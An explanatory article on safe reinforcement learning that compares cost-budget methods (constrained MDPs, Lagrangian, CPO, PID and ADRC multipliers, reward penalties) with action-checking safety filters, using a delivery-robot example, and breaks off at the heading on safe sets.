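# Guaranteeing a safety level without losing task performance in reinforcement learning

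## What a guaranteed safety level means and what performance is compared with

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The total reward that a policy collects in an episode, such as one game or one delivery trip, is its return. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the method for problems where the goal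 is obvious but the way to reach it is not, such as winning at chess.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent, which explores at random, executes undesired actions many times before it finds a good policy. These actions are harmless in a simulator, but on a robot that works beside people they may injure someone. The finished policy can also be dangerous, because an agent trained only to maximize reward has no reason to avoid an unsafe shortcut that earns a high reward.

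Researchers in safe reinforcement learning don't agree on what "safe" means. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find the term used for consistent performance, respecting safety constraints, having the right objective and accepting human intervention. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list five definitions, one of which requires only that the agent can always return to any state it has visited, so that its mistakes are reversible. The argument over guarantees is about safety constraints, but even this sense is loosely defined. A much-quoted definition by Javier García and Fernando Fernández refers to respecting constraints during "learning and/or deployment", and much of the disagreement is about whether the constraints must hold during learning, deployment or both.

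### Cost, and the budget for it

The obvious way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one, but somebody then has to choose the size of the penalty. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) object in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* that balancing the constraint against the main objective in this way takes extensive domain knowledge or further data analysis. It is easier to say "at most two collisions in a hundred trips" than how many points a collision is worth, so the usual approach records unsafe events in a second signal, the cost, and sets a limit on it.

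The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. In the notation of a single cost, the problem is:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] and C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, d is the cost budget, and E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy's choices. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls the policies that meet the limit the feasible set. The solution is the feasible policy with the highest return.

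Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with a return of 10 and a collision probability of 0.05, take a long route with a return of 6 and no collisions, or wait at the depot with a return of 0 and no collisions. A collision costs 1 and ends the trip, so the expected cost of a trip equals the probability of a collision.

Without a limit on expected cost, the robot should always take the short route. With a budget of d = 0.02, always taking the short route would exceed this limit, because its expected cost is 0.05, while always taking the long route would use none of the budget. The best policy mixes the two. If the robot takes the short route on a fraction p of trips, the expected cost is 0.05p, which reaches 0.02 at p = 0.4. The expected return is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6.

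The best policy in a constrained problem may be randomised. Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomisation with problems that have several constraints, but one is enough, as Csaba Szepesvári showed in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). The example in the post has two states, a single constraint, and one move that the main reward favours and the constraint penalises. Randomised policies beat every deterministic one, and in the worst case a ban on randomising loses the entire difference between the best policy and the worst. For the delivery robot, a ban would cut the return from 7.6 to 6. Szepesvári also concedes that randomisation "is just too hard to sell" in many applications, because it raises questions of accountability. The robot that earns 7.6, for example, meets a limit of 0.02 on average, but its chance of a collision is 0.05 on each trip by the short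 route.

### What people mean by a guarantee

The CMDP formula limits an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven constraint formulations in common use, and most of them limit something else. Some bound the expected cost over an episode or the expected time in unsafe states, some bound the cost at each step, and the strictest must hold with probability one. The differences are easy to miss because researchers use the word "safe" for all of them.

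Limiting the average cost makes sense when costs add up. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the examples of resource consumption and wear and tear, where some cost is acceptable if it stays low in expectation, but argues that the same formula is a poor fit for catastrophes. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated test tasks, has a customary cost limit of 25, but 25 crashes would be unacceptable for a car.

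A different guarantee limits the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the system visits during the episode lies in a given safe region. For the delivery robot, a limit of 0.02 on expected cost is equivalent to a limit of 0.02 on the probability of collision because a trip contains at most one collision, but the two limits are not equivalent in general. Suppose a robot strays into a forbidden zone on one trip in a hundred and stays there for 50 steps, each with a cost of 1. Its probability of failure is 0.01 and its expected cost is 0.5, so it meets a probability limit of 0.02 but not an expected cost limit of 0.02.

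The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the second also limits the first. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that the undiscounted expected-cost constraint is a conservative substitute for the probability constraint, which makes it safe to use but possibly too restrictive. The inequality gives no useful bound at a limit of 25, since no probability exceeds 1. It also doesn't hold when costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost, so a policy that crashes at that step on every trip still meets a discounted budget of 0.02.

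The hard constraint forbids any failure. Wagner and colleagues define it as a probability of zero that the cost is ever positive. Since costs cannot be negative, this is the same as a CMDP with a budget of zero, the only budget at which the average and hard constraints coincide. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), by Brunke and colleagues, sorts constraints into three levels. The lowest level contains constraints that a method merely encourages, the middle contains constraints that hold with probability p, and the highest contains hard constraints, where p = 1.

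A guarantee that must never be broken can also apply to a budget, in which case the total cost must stay within a limit with probability one. For example, an electric car may use all of its charge on a trip but never more, however unlucky the trip is. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this into a rule for single steps by tracking the remaining budget and requiring the cost of each step to fit within it.

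All of these are statements about a policy. Philip Thomas's group makes a statement about the procedure that produces the policy. Let D be the data, a(D) the policy that the learning algorithm outputs from them, and g a measure of undesirable behaviour that is at most zero when the behaviour is acceptable. The requirement is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

and the data are the only source of randomness in it. With δ = 0.05, an engineer who repeated the whole exercise many times, with new data each time, would get an unacceptable policy at most one time in twenty. The formula puts no limit on accidents under the policy in hand. That depends on g, which the user chooses, and in the group's reinforcement learning algorithm g is itself a difference of averages: the expected amount of undesirable behaviour under the new policy, less the expected amount under the old one. The group tested this on simulated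 insulin dosing for diabetes. The guarantee there was that, with high probability, low blood sugar would be no more prevalent than under the existing treatment. It might still be prevalent.

"Safe with 95% probability" can mean that 95% of trips end without a collision, or that there is 95% confidence that the average cost is within budget, which still allows collisions on many trips. Some papers state both numbers. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for synthesising control policies, uses ε for the episodes and δ for the procedure. With confidence at least 1 − δ, the chance that an episode violates the safety constraints or earns less than a declared minimum return is at most ε. This definition is also unusual in covering performance as well as safety, since most guarantees in the field set no minimum return.

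### During training, or only afterwards

A safety guarantee can apply during training, after convergence, or both. Wachi and colleagues' catalogue of algorithms marks which of these theoretical guarantees each algorithm has. It lists neither for several of the best-known CMDP methods, including constrained policy optimisation and the standard Lagrangian algorithms. Where guarantees exist for limits on total cost, they mostly apply after convergence. Most methods with limits on single steps have guarantees for both periods.

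Whether training needs a safety guarantee depends on where it happens. Wagner and colleagues assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no damage, so they consider only the safety of the resulting policy. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees in both training and operation. Wachi and colleagues note that methods that learn from a fixed set of existing records avoid violations during training because the learner never interacts with the real system. The insulin experiment used this approach, with data from the treatment policy already in use.

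Learning on the real system from the first episode is harder. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical guarantee, proving that with high probability its algorithm keeps the expected cost within d at every episode. This probability is over the course of learning, and the limit applies to an average, so single episodes may exceed it even when the theorem holds. The paper acknowledges that no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Its assumptions include a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy whose expected cost is below d by a fixed margin under every system the prior allows.

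Mestres and colleagues prove a similar result for a sequence of policy updates. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy violates the constraint by more than a small amount. This amount depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs per update. The probability that the bound fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. An engineer who wants no violation can tighten the limit by the same amount in advance, but this lowers the return somewhat.

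### Where the return goes

Three separate losses can reduce a safe agent's return below what it would have been with no safety requirement.

The constraint loss is the return of the best unconstrained policy minus the return of the best safe policy. For the delivery robot, it is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4 with a budget of 0.02, and 10 − 6 = 4 with a budget of zero. Between zero and 0.05, each extra 0.01 of budget adds 0.8 to the return. Above 0.05, the constraint no longer binds, so the robot can take the short route every time and the loss is zero.

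The conservatism loss comes from forbidding safe behaviour. If a mechanism allows the robot to do only what it can verify as safe, and its model of the long route is too poor to verify that route, the robot waits and earns 0 when it could safely have earned 6. Krasowski and colleagues allow for this by defining the actions a verifier can prove safe as a subset of the safe actions. The verifier overestimates the range of states that might follow, so it may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Safety margins on a cost budget cause a smaller loss of the same kind. If the engineer tightens the robot's budget from 0.02 to 0.015, the share of short trips falls from 40% to 30% and the return from 7.6 to 7.2.

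The learning loss is the gap in reward between the trained policy and the best policy that the safety requirement allows, or the extra data needed to close that gap. A robot that takes the long route on five trips out of six and waits on the sixth earns 5 when 6 is attainable. More training may fix this, but not always. Wagner and colleagues construct a tiny problem in which constrained policy optimisation, with a cost budget of zero, never improves on its starting point. In this problem, a risky action becomes available one step after the rewarding action. The algorithm's updates aim only to reduce cost, so it never becomes more likely to take the rewarding action, even though it could take that action and then avoid the risky one. If the initial policy takes the rewarding action half the time, the algorithm never earns more than half of what the best zero-cost policy earns.

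| Situation | What the robot does | Return | Return lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on cost | Short route on every trip | 10 | None |
| Budget of 0.02 | Short route on 40% of trips, long route on the rest | 7.6 | Constraint 2.4 |
| Budget of zero | Long route on every trip | 6 | Constraint 4 |
| Budget of zero, only waiting verified | Waits | 0 | Constraint 4, conservatism 6 |
| Budget of zero, training stops short | Long route on five trips in six | 5 | Constraint 4, learning 1 |

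A claim of "no loss of performance" is false if performance is compared with the best unconstrained policy and the constraint binds. A constraint binds when no policy with the highest possible return meets the limit, so every policy that meets it has a lower return, whatever algorithm is used. Wachi and colleagues observe this consequence across the field, where stricter formulations usually bring higher safety and lower reward. Gu and colleagues warn that a budget of zero may bring "lousy reward performance".

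The claim can be true when performance is compared with that of the best safe policy. Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argues that the supposed trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent", and proves that an agent trained behind a sufficiently permissive filter achieves the same asymptotic return as the best safe policy. Assuming a sufficiently permissive filter removes the conservatism loss. Because the result is asymptotic, the learning loss vanishes in the long run, whatever happened during training. The constraint loss remains, but the comparison doesn't count it. Under Oh's theorem, the delivery robot's long-run return would be 6, which is the most that safety allows and 4 less than the return from the short route. Wagner and colleagues prove convergence to the same baseline, the highest reward among zero-cost policies, for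 an idealised form of their algorithm in problems with finitely many states and actions.

Where a working policy already exists, it is the natural baseline, and an algorithm that finds no acceptable improvement can return it unchanged. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper from Thomas's group, allows an algorithm to return "No Solution Found" for this purpose. It also notes that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies every safety requirement, as does the robot that waits at the depot. A safety guarantee is therefore of little use unless the accompanying return is also stated.

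### Who holds which view

Machine-learning researchers who work on constrained optimisation want the agent to learn within a cost budget. They solve the CMDP directly, often with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that training adjusts until the policy meets the budget. Vignola, Wagner, Mestres and their colleagues all take this approach but disagree on whether the budget may be positive and whether it must hold during training. They object that the main alternative, a mechanism that corrects single actions, does not, in the words of Mestres and colleagues, "directly address the problem of optimizing a policy subject to safety constraints".

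Researchers in control theory and formal methods, such as Krasowski and colleagues in Munich, prefer to check every action before the system executes it, using a safety filter that replaces any action that could lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. They consider constrained optimisation a soft method, suitable where an unsafe action does no serious damage, and think disastrous failures call for a hard guarantee. They accept that their method applies only when there is a model that covers everything the real system might do. The camps do not divide strictly by department. One of Mestres's co-authors at Caltech is Aaron Ames, a leading developer of control barrier functions, the mathematical tool that many safety filters use.

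The high-confidence learning group around Philip Thomas at the University of Massachusetts runs a statistical safety test on the trained policy, using data that played no part in choosing it, and releases the policy only if it passes. The user decides what probability of failure is tolerable. The group doesn't require certainty because, according to its website, UMass' *AI Safety*, an algorithm that had to be certain would be "paralyzed with indecision".

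## The case for learning within a cost budget

For many tasks, nobody can write down in advance which actions are dangerous. A four-legged robot crossing a cluttered floor coordinates twelve joints and locates obstacles with a coarse distance sensor, so no simple rule identifies the joint movements that end in a collision. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained such a robot in simulation and argue that in cases like this the agent has to learn to avoid hazards. A cost budget lets it learn from a signal that records each collision after it happens, so the designer needs no model of how the robot moves.

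The methods also suit large neural networks, because the simplest of them add only one number to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained networks with thousands of parameters to control a simulated humanoid with a 102-dimensional state. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that work from first-person colour images.

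The designer can also state the acceptable risk directly instead of choosing a weight for collisions in the reward. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) observe in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because there is no straightforward relation between a weight and the cost of the resulting policy.

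The guarantee is that the policy's average cost stays within the budget, and performance is measured against the best policy that meets the same budget. On this view, the constraint loss, which is the return lost even by this best policy because of the budget, results from the designer's choice of budget. A method should therefore be judged only on the return lost beyond the constraint loss.

### From a limit to a price

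A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the budget into a price per unit of cost. The Lagrangian is the return minus the price of any cost above the budget:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

An imaginary opponent sees the policy, then sets λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ without limit. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the return R(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

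Lagrangian methods reverse the order, so that the price comes first and the policy second. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, and the rest of L is the expected total of r − λc. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward, and any standard algorithm can work on it. What remains is to find the right price, which training does by alternating two updates:

1. Improve the policy on the reward r − λc.
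2. Measure the policy's cost and set λ to max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

For the delivery robot with a budget of 0.02, always taking the short route gives L = 10 − 0.03λ, and always taking the long route gives L = 6 + 0.02λ. Both equal 7.6 at λ = 80, which is also the return of the best mixture of routes. This value of λ is the rate at which the best return rises with the budget, so each extra 0.01 of budget adds 0.8 to the return.

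The best response is to take the short route on every trip when λ is below 80, and the long route on every trip when λ is above 80. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 100, and the robot finds the best response at every update. For the first 27 updates the robot always takes the short route, which puts it at two and a half times its budget, and λ rises by 3 per update to 81. The robot then switches to the long route, and λ falls by 2 per update until the robot switches back. In the long run the rises and falls must cancel, so the robot takes the short route in 40% of updates. The average of the policies over all updates is the optimal mixture, but none of the individual policies is optimal.

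Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same failure in a monitoring task. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a middle one. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task. But depending on the Lagrange multipliers, which set the weight of each constraint, the best response is either to spend half the time in the middle or to stay in one outer region forever. At the correct multipliers every policy scores equally, so knowing them does not identify the right one. More generally, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a deterministic best policy, so no set of multipliers can make a randomised policy the only best one.

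Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to update the multiplier λ after training. The network receives λ as an extra input and learns how to act for every value of it, so the updates switch its behaviour during operation. After each collision, a delivery robot built this way would take the long route until it had made up the overspending. They prove that the long-run average then meets the requirements with probability one, and that the average return comes within an amount proportional to η of the best possible. In a test with four regions, which required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The theorem covers only long-run averages, so it doesn't limit the number of individual weeks in which the agent fails to meet them.

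### What the zero-duality-gap theorem settles

Setting the penalty on cost before choosing the policy gives a value at least as high as the best return within the budget. The difference is the duality gap. If it is positive, even the best penalty gives a value that no policy within the budget can reach. The gap is zero in well-behaved convex problems, but the return is not a concave function of the policy, so for a long time researchers used Lagrangian methods without knowing how much they might lose.

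Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and any blend of two achievable sets of shares is achievable. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, and a known result in optimisation implies that the gap is zero. For the delivery robot, the best return rises in a straight line as the budget grows, then stays flat.

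Costs cannot be negative, so no policy can keep its cost strictly below a budget of zero. Slater's condition therefore fails at zero, which is the budget a hard constraint requires. The duality gap may still be zero there, as it is for the delivery robot, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem also concerns all possible policies, whereas a real agent has a finite network. Paternain and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state. The value found by pricing then falls short of the true optimum by at most

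(B₀ + ‖λ‖B) × ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ bounds the reward, B bounds the cost signals, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. With γ = 0.99 the last factor is 100ε, and a high price of safety enlarges the error further. The paper concedes that most networks in use don't satisfy the assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. Restrictions of this kind can matter a great deal. If the delivery robot's network could output only one fixed route, the robot could earn at most 6 within its budget, although pricing would still give a value of 7.6.

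Training raises a separate difficulty because the paper's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the current policy meets the budget. The theorem assumes that, for every penalty weight, the learning algorithm finds a policy within a fixed distance of the best one, and it shows only that the value of the penalized problem approaches the optimum. In the paper's experiment, an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges while avoiding the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When the researchers computed the best response exactly, the gap between the problem's value and the optimum effectively vanished. When they took a single learning step between updates to the penalty weight, as practical algorithms do, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. With a very coarse policy, which treated large blocks of the map as one state, the agent couldn't learn the task at all.

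The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range and the policy must allow for the whole range. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

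### Constrained Policy Optimization

Lagrangian methods promise a policy within the budget only at the end of training. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy along the way close to the budget as well. CPO writes the limit into each update, and works out a new multiplier from scratch each time instead of letting one drift. An update has five steps:

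1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate from them how a small change in the network would alter the return and the cost, and how far the current cost is from the budget.
3. Find the change that raises the predicted return most, provided that the predicted cost stays within the budget and the new policy stays close to the old one.
4. If no such change exists, because the current policy is already too far over budget, ignore the reward and make the change that lowers cost fastest.
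5. Shrink the change until the estimates from the batch confirm that it meets the limits.

Closeness in the third step is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it must not exceed a step size δ. The restriction matters because CPO predicts the new policy's cost as if it would visit the same states as the old one. The further the policies diverge, the worse this prediction becomes. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

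C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost if the old policy chooses all later actions. The bound applies separately to each update, so the permitted excess doesn't accumulate over training. However, the bound is loose, and with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it permits an excess of up to 1,400 times ε.

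A stricter version of the update adds a penalty for any divergence between the old and new policies to the limit itself, and it provably never exceeds the budget if the first policy is within it. Achiam and colleagues rejected this version because its steps would be too small to be practical, and accepted that the policy might exceed the budget in exchange for faster learning. The working algorithm also departs from the theory by using linear approximations of the return and cost, estimating everything from a finite batch, and solving the equations only approximately. The bound covers none of these errors, which is why CPO needs its fourth and fifth steps. The researchers also created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the agent's cost, which almost completely offset the errors in their tests.

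In those tests, simulated robots had to run in a circle wider than the safe area or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the simpler tasks and close to it in the others. A Lagrangian method with the same type of policy update usually ended within the budget but did not always stay there during training. With a four-legged robot, this method appeared safe until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could substantially lower the return.

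CPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods did not last. Stooke and colleagues, who include CPO's first author, report that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better in a later comparison on Safety Gym, a predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. CPO also has the weakness that Wagner and colleagues found, and may never learn the task when the budget is zero.

### Damping the multiplier

Lagrangian methods oscillate for a reason familiar in control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of how far the cost has exceeded the budget, a mechanism engineers call integral control. While the cost is above the budget, the total keeps growing, even if the cost is already falling. The multiplier therefore peaks just as the cost returns to the budget, and it pushes the cost well below that level. The agent then gives up reward needlessly until the total has fallen, and the cycle repeats.

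Stooke and colleagues added the two other terms of the PID controller, the standard device in industrial control, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × running total of excess + K_D × recent rise in cost)

The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess cost and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term responds when cost rises, even before it reaches the limit, but not when cost falls. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method, so adding the two terms takes only a few lines of code.

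On one of the harder Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term removed the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200 while the return stayed high. A much larger integral term could also suppress them, but the penalty weight then jumped between extremes and the final return fell. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The controller's settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the right penalty weight is ten times higher too, and all the settings are wrong. Rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's influence made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

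PID control adds three settings to tune, and no theorem bounds its violations during training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that PID control often does no better than the plain update in practice.

### The refinements of 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC adds a temporary cost limit that starts at the policy's current cost and gradually falls to the real limit, so that an unsafe initial policy doesn't produce a very large Lagrange multiplier. It also adds an estimator that tracks how the cost drifts as the policy changes, and corrects the multiplier before an excess over the limit builds up. PID is a special case of the resulting formula.

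The paper's headline claim is that violations fell by up to 74%. That figure matches the best setting in a parameter sweep on one driving task, where the violation rate fell from 79% with PID to 20%. The gains were smaller in the main comparison, which used four standard learning algorithms on two tasks.

| Learning algorithm | CarPush: plain | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
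|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% | 75% | 73% | 71% |

*Violation rates during training, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues.*

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but on RacecarGoal with DDPG or TD3, its improvement over PID is smaller than the variation between runs. Even the best combination was over the limit 29% of the time.

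Yu and colleagues trace the instability to how the Lagrange multiplier is chosen. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the policy is under budget and the highest allowed value if it is over. Their method, structural dual adaptation, replaces this abrupt switch with a smooth curve by adding a term that penalises extreme values. It also computes a second average cost that gives more weight to high-return episodes, because training will reinforce the behaviour in them. The multiplier becomes positive once the sum of the two averages exceeds the budget. If high-return episodes cost the same as the rest, this happens when the average cost passes half the budget, so the method starts penalising cost early, but the agent may leave some of its budget unused.

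Yu and colleagues prove bounds on both the excess cost and the lost return for small problems in which the policy is a table and its objective includes a bonus for randomness. Let β be the strength of the multiplier's response. If the highest allowed multiplier is large enough, the excess over the budget is at most a constant divided by the product of β and the Slater gap, while the bound on lost return grows in proportion to β. A stronger response therefore tightens the safety guarantee but loosens the performance guarantee. One value of β gives the exact optimum, but calculating it requires the optimal multiplier, which is not known in advance. In experiments with neural networks on HASARD, a benchmark played from first-person images, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within the budget. In four of those six, its cost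 was also lower than the human baseline's.

A single multiplier penalizes violations equally in every state, so the agent may be too cautious where there is no danger and too bold where there is. One response is to train a second network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state, but these multipliers oscillate even more than a single one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that a high multiplier at a hazard also raises the multipliers of nearby safe states, and that the network can forget the multiplier for a hazard the policy has stopped visiting. They add a penalty on the square of each violation, which acts immediately, and calculate a target multiplier for each state that the network learns to reproduce. Under standard assumptions, they prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the process settles on is safe and optimal. This is stronger than keeping within an average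 budget, because the limit applies from every possible starting state. However, their formulation assumes that each action has a single predictable outcome.

The fourth refinement, constraint-sensitive policy optimization, adjusts the size of the correction to the cost's sensitivity, meaning how strongly cost responds to the network's parameters. A given excess over the budget may need a larger parameter change when sensitivity is low. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a term to the multiplier equal to a constant times the excess, divided by the square of the sensitivity. The term is zero whenever the policy is within budget, and they prove that it leaves the candidate solutions of the original problem unchanged. In their navigation and locomotion tests, agents returned to safety faster and kept more of their reward than under rival methods.

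### Putting the penalty in the reward

A much simpler alternative replaces the budget with a fixed penalty for each unsafe event. Many engineers set the penalty by trial and error, but the approach also has theoretical support. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) consider tasks in which the agent must avoid failure altogether. They prove that some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy both safe and as good as any safe policy can be, and that any larger penalty does the same. For the delivery robot, any penalty above 80 per collision makes the long route the best choice, and the robot then earns 6, the most it can earn with a budget of zero.

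A fixed penalty thus works for a budget of zero, which the zero-duality-gap theorem doesn't cover, but fails for the budget of 0.02. No penalty makes the mixture of routes the unique best policy, because one route is better when the penalty is below 80 and the other is better above 80.

The result is somewhat weaker for algorithms that reward the agent for acting randomly, as many popular ones do to encourage exploration. Such an agent gives every action some probability, including dangerous ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that a large enough penalty makes the policy safe to within any chosen tolerance, but not perfectly safe.

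A penalty can also handle a positive budget if it applies to the excess of the average cost over the budget rather than to each event. With a factor of 100 on the excess, the delivery robot gains from raising its share of short trips up to 40% and loses from going beyond that, so it settles on the optimal mixture. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) state a theorem of this type for their algorithm IP3O in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Under Slater's condition, a factor at least as large as the optimal multiplier gives a solution of the constrained problem. IP3O also gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the budget, to steer it away from the limit early. In the robot example, with any factor above 80, this bonus would push the share of short trips below 40%, which is a conservatism loss.

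Even with these results, the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty. The smallest sufficient penalty depends on the reward, the discount factor and the behaviour of the environment, and Massiani and colleagues say that it is often impossible to compute. A very large penalty would satisfy their theorem, but the theorem covers only the best policy for a given penalty, which an agent may not find in training. When Achiam and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with a penalty of 1, it maximised its reward and incurred enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided costs and never learned to earn any reward. A large penalty leaves the optimum intact but increases the learning loss, because an agent that meets heavy penalties early may stop trying the behaviour from which it would learn the task. An adjustable multiplier removes the need to guess a penalty, but it introduces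 the swings that PID and its successors are designed to damp.

### Violations during training

Critics object that an agent that learns from the cost signal must first incur the cost. ADRC, one of the newest methods, has violation rates of 29% to 71%, so these algorithms are still far from safe learning. CPO comes closest to answering the objection, but its guarantee allows the agent to exceed the cost budget by some amount at every update and covers only the idealised algorithm.

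Wagner and colleagues rely on the usual reply that training can take place in simulation. Stooke and colleagues note that errors made while learning simulated locomotion or video games do no harm. The training record then matters only as a measure of wasted effort.

Some researchers on this side of the dispute don't accept the reply. Stooke and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as avoiding hazards throughout learning, and Achiam and colleagues had in mind a factory robot arm that learns around people. In training on real machines, better damping reduces accidents but doesn't guarantee that they stay below any stated level.

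Simulation also doesn't guarantee that the final policy is within budget. If an engineer stops the delivery robot's training at a random update, there is a 40% chance that the policy always takes the short route, where the collision probability is 0.05, above the limit of 0.02. Damping makes this less likely. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested final policies on a simulated swimming robot, ADRC cut the violation rate from 38% to 12% with TRPO and raised the reward. With PPO, it cut the rate from 28% to 14% and left the reward almost unchanged.

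## The case for checking every action before it is executed

Even the best-damped Lagrangian methods leave a policy some chance of failing. Researchers in control theory and formal methods consider that unacceptable when a single failure would be catastrophic. Oh and colleagues point out that engineers design safety-critical machines for an operational design domain, a set of conditions under which a given kind of failure should never happen. If a driverless car's domain is dry city streets, it must avoid pedestrians on every such street, and a low average collision rate across the fleet doesn't meet that requirement.

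A safety filter, which checks every action before it is executed, enforces a hard constraint at every step of training and operation, provided that its model of the system is right. Performance here means return compared with that of the best policy that never fails, so the return that any policy must give up to avoid failure doesn't count as lost performance.

A filter also separates safety from the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) argue that simple methods may be enough to enforce the safety rules even when the learning algorithm is complex. Their filter uses only the situation and the proposed action, so an engineer can change the network or the reward without redoing the safety proof. Oh and colleagues note that one filter can work for any number of tasks, as long as the system's behaviour and the definition of failure stay the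 same.

Krasowski and colleagues describe several ways that training alone can produce an unsafe policy. The reward may omit a detail that the agent then exploits, or situations may arise that differ from any in training. A filter blocks the unsafe action whatever its cause.

### The safe set

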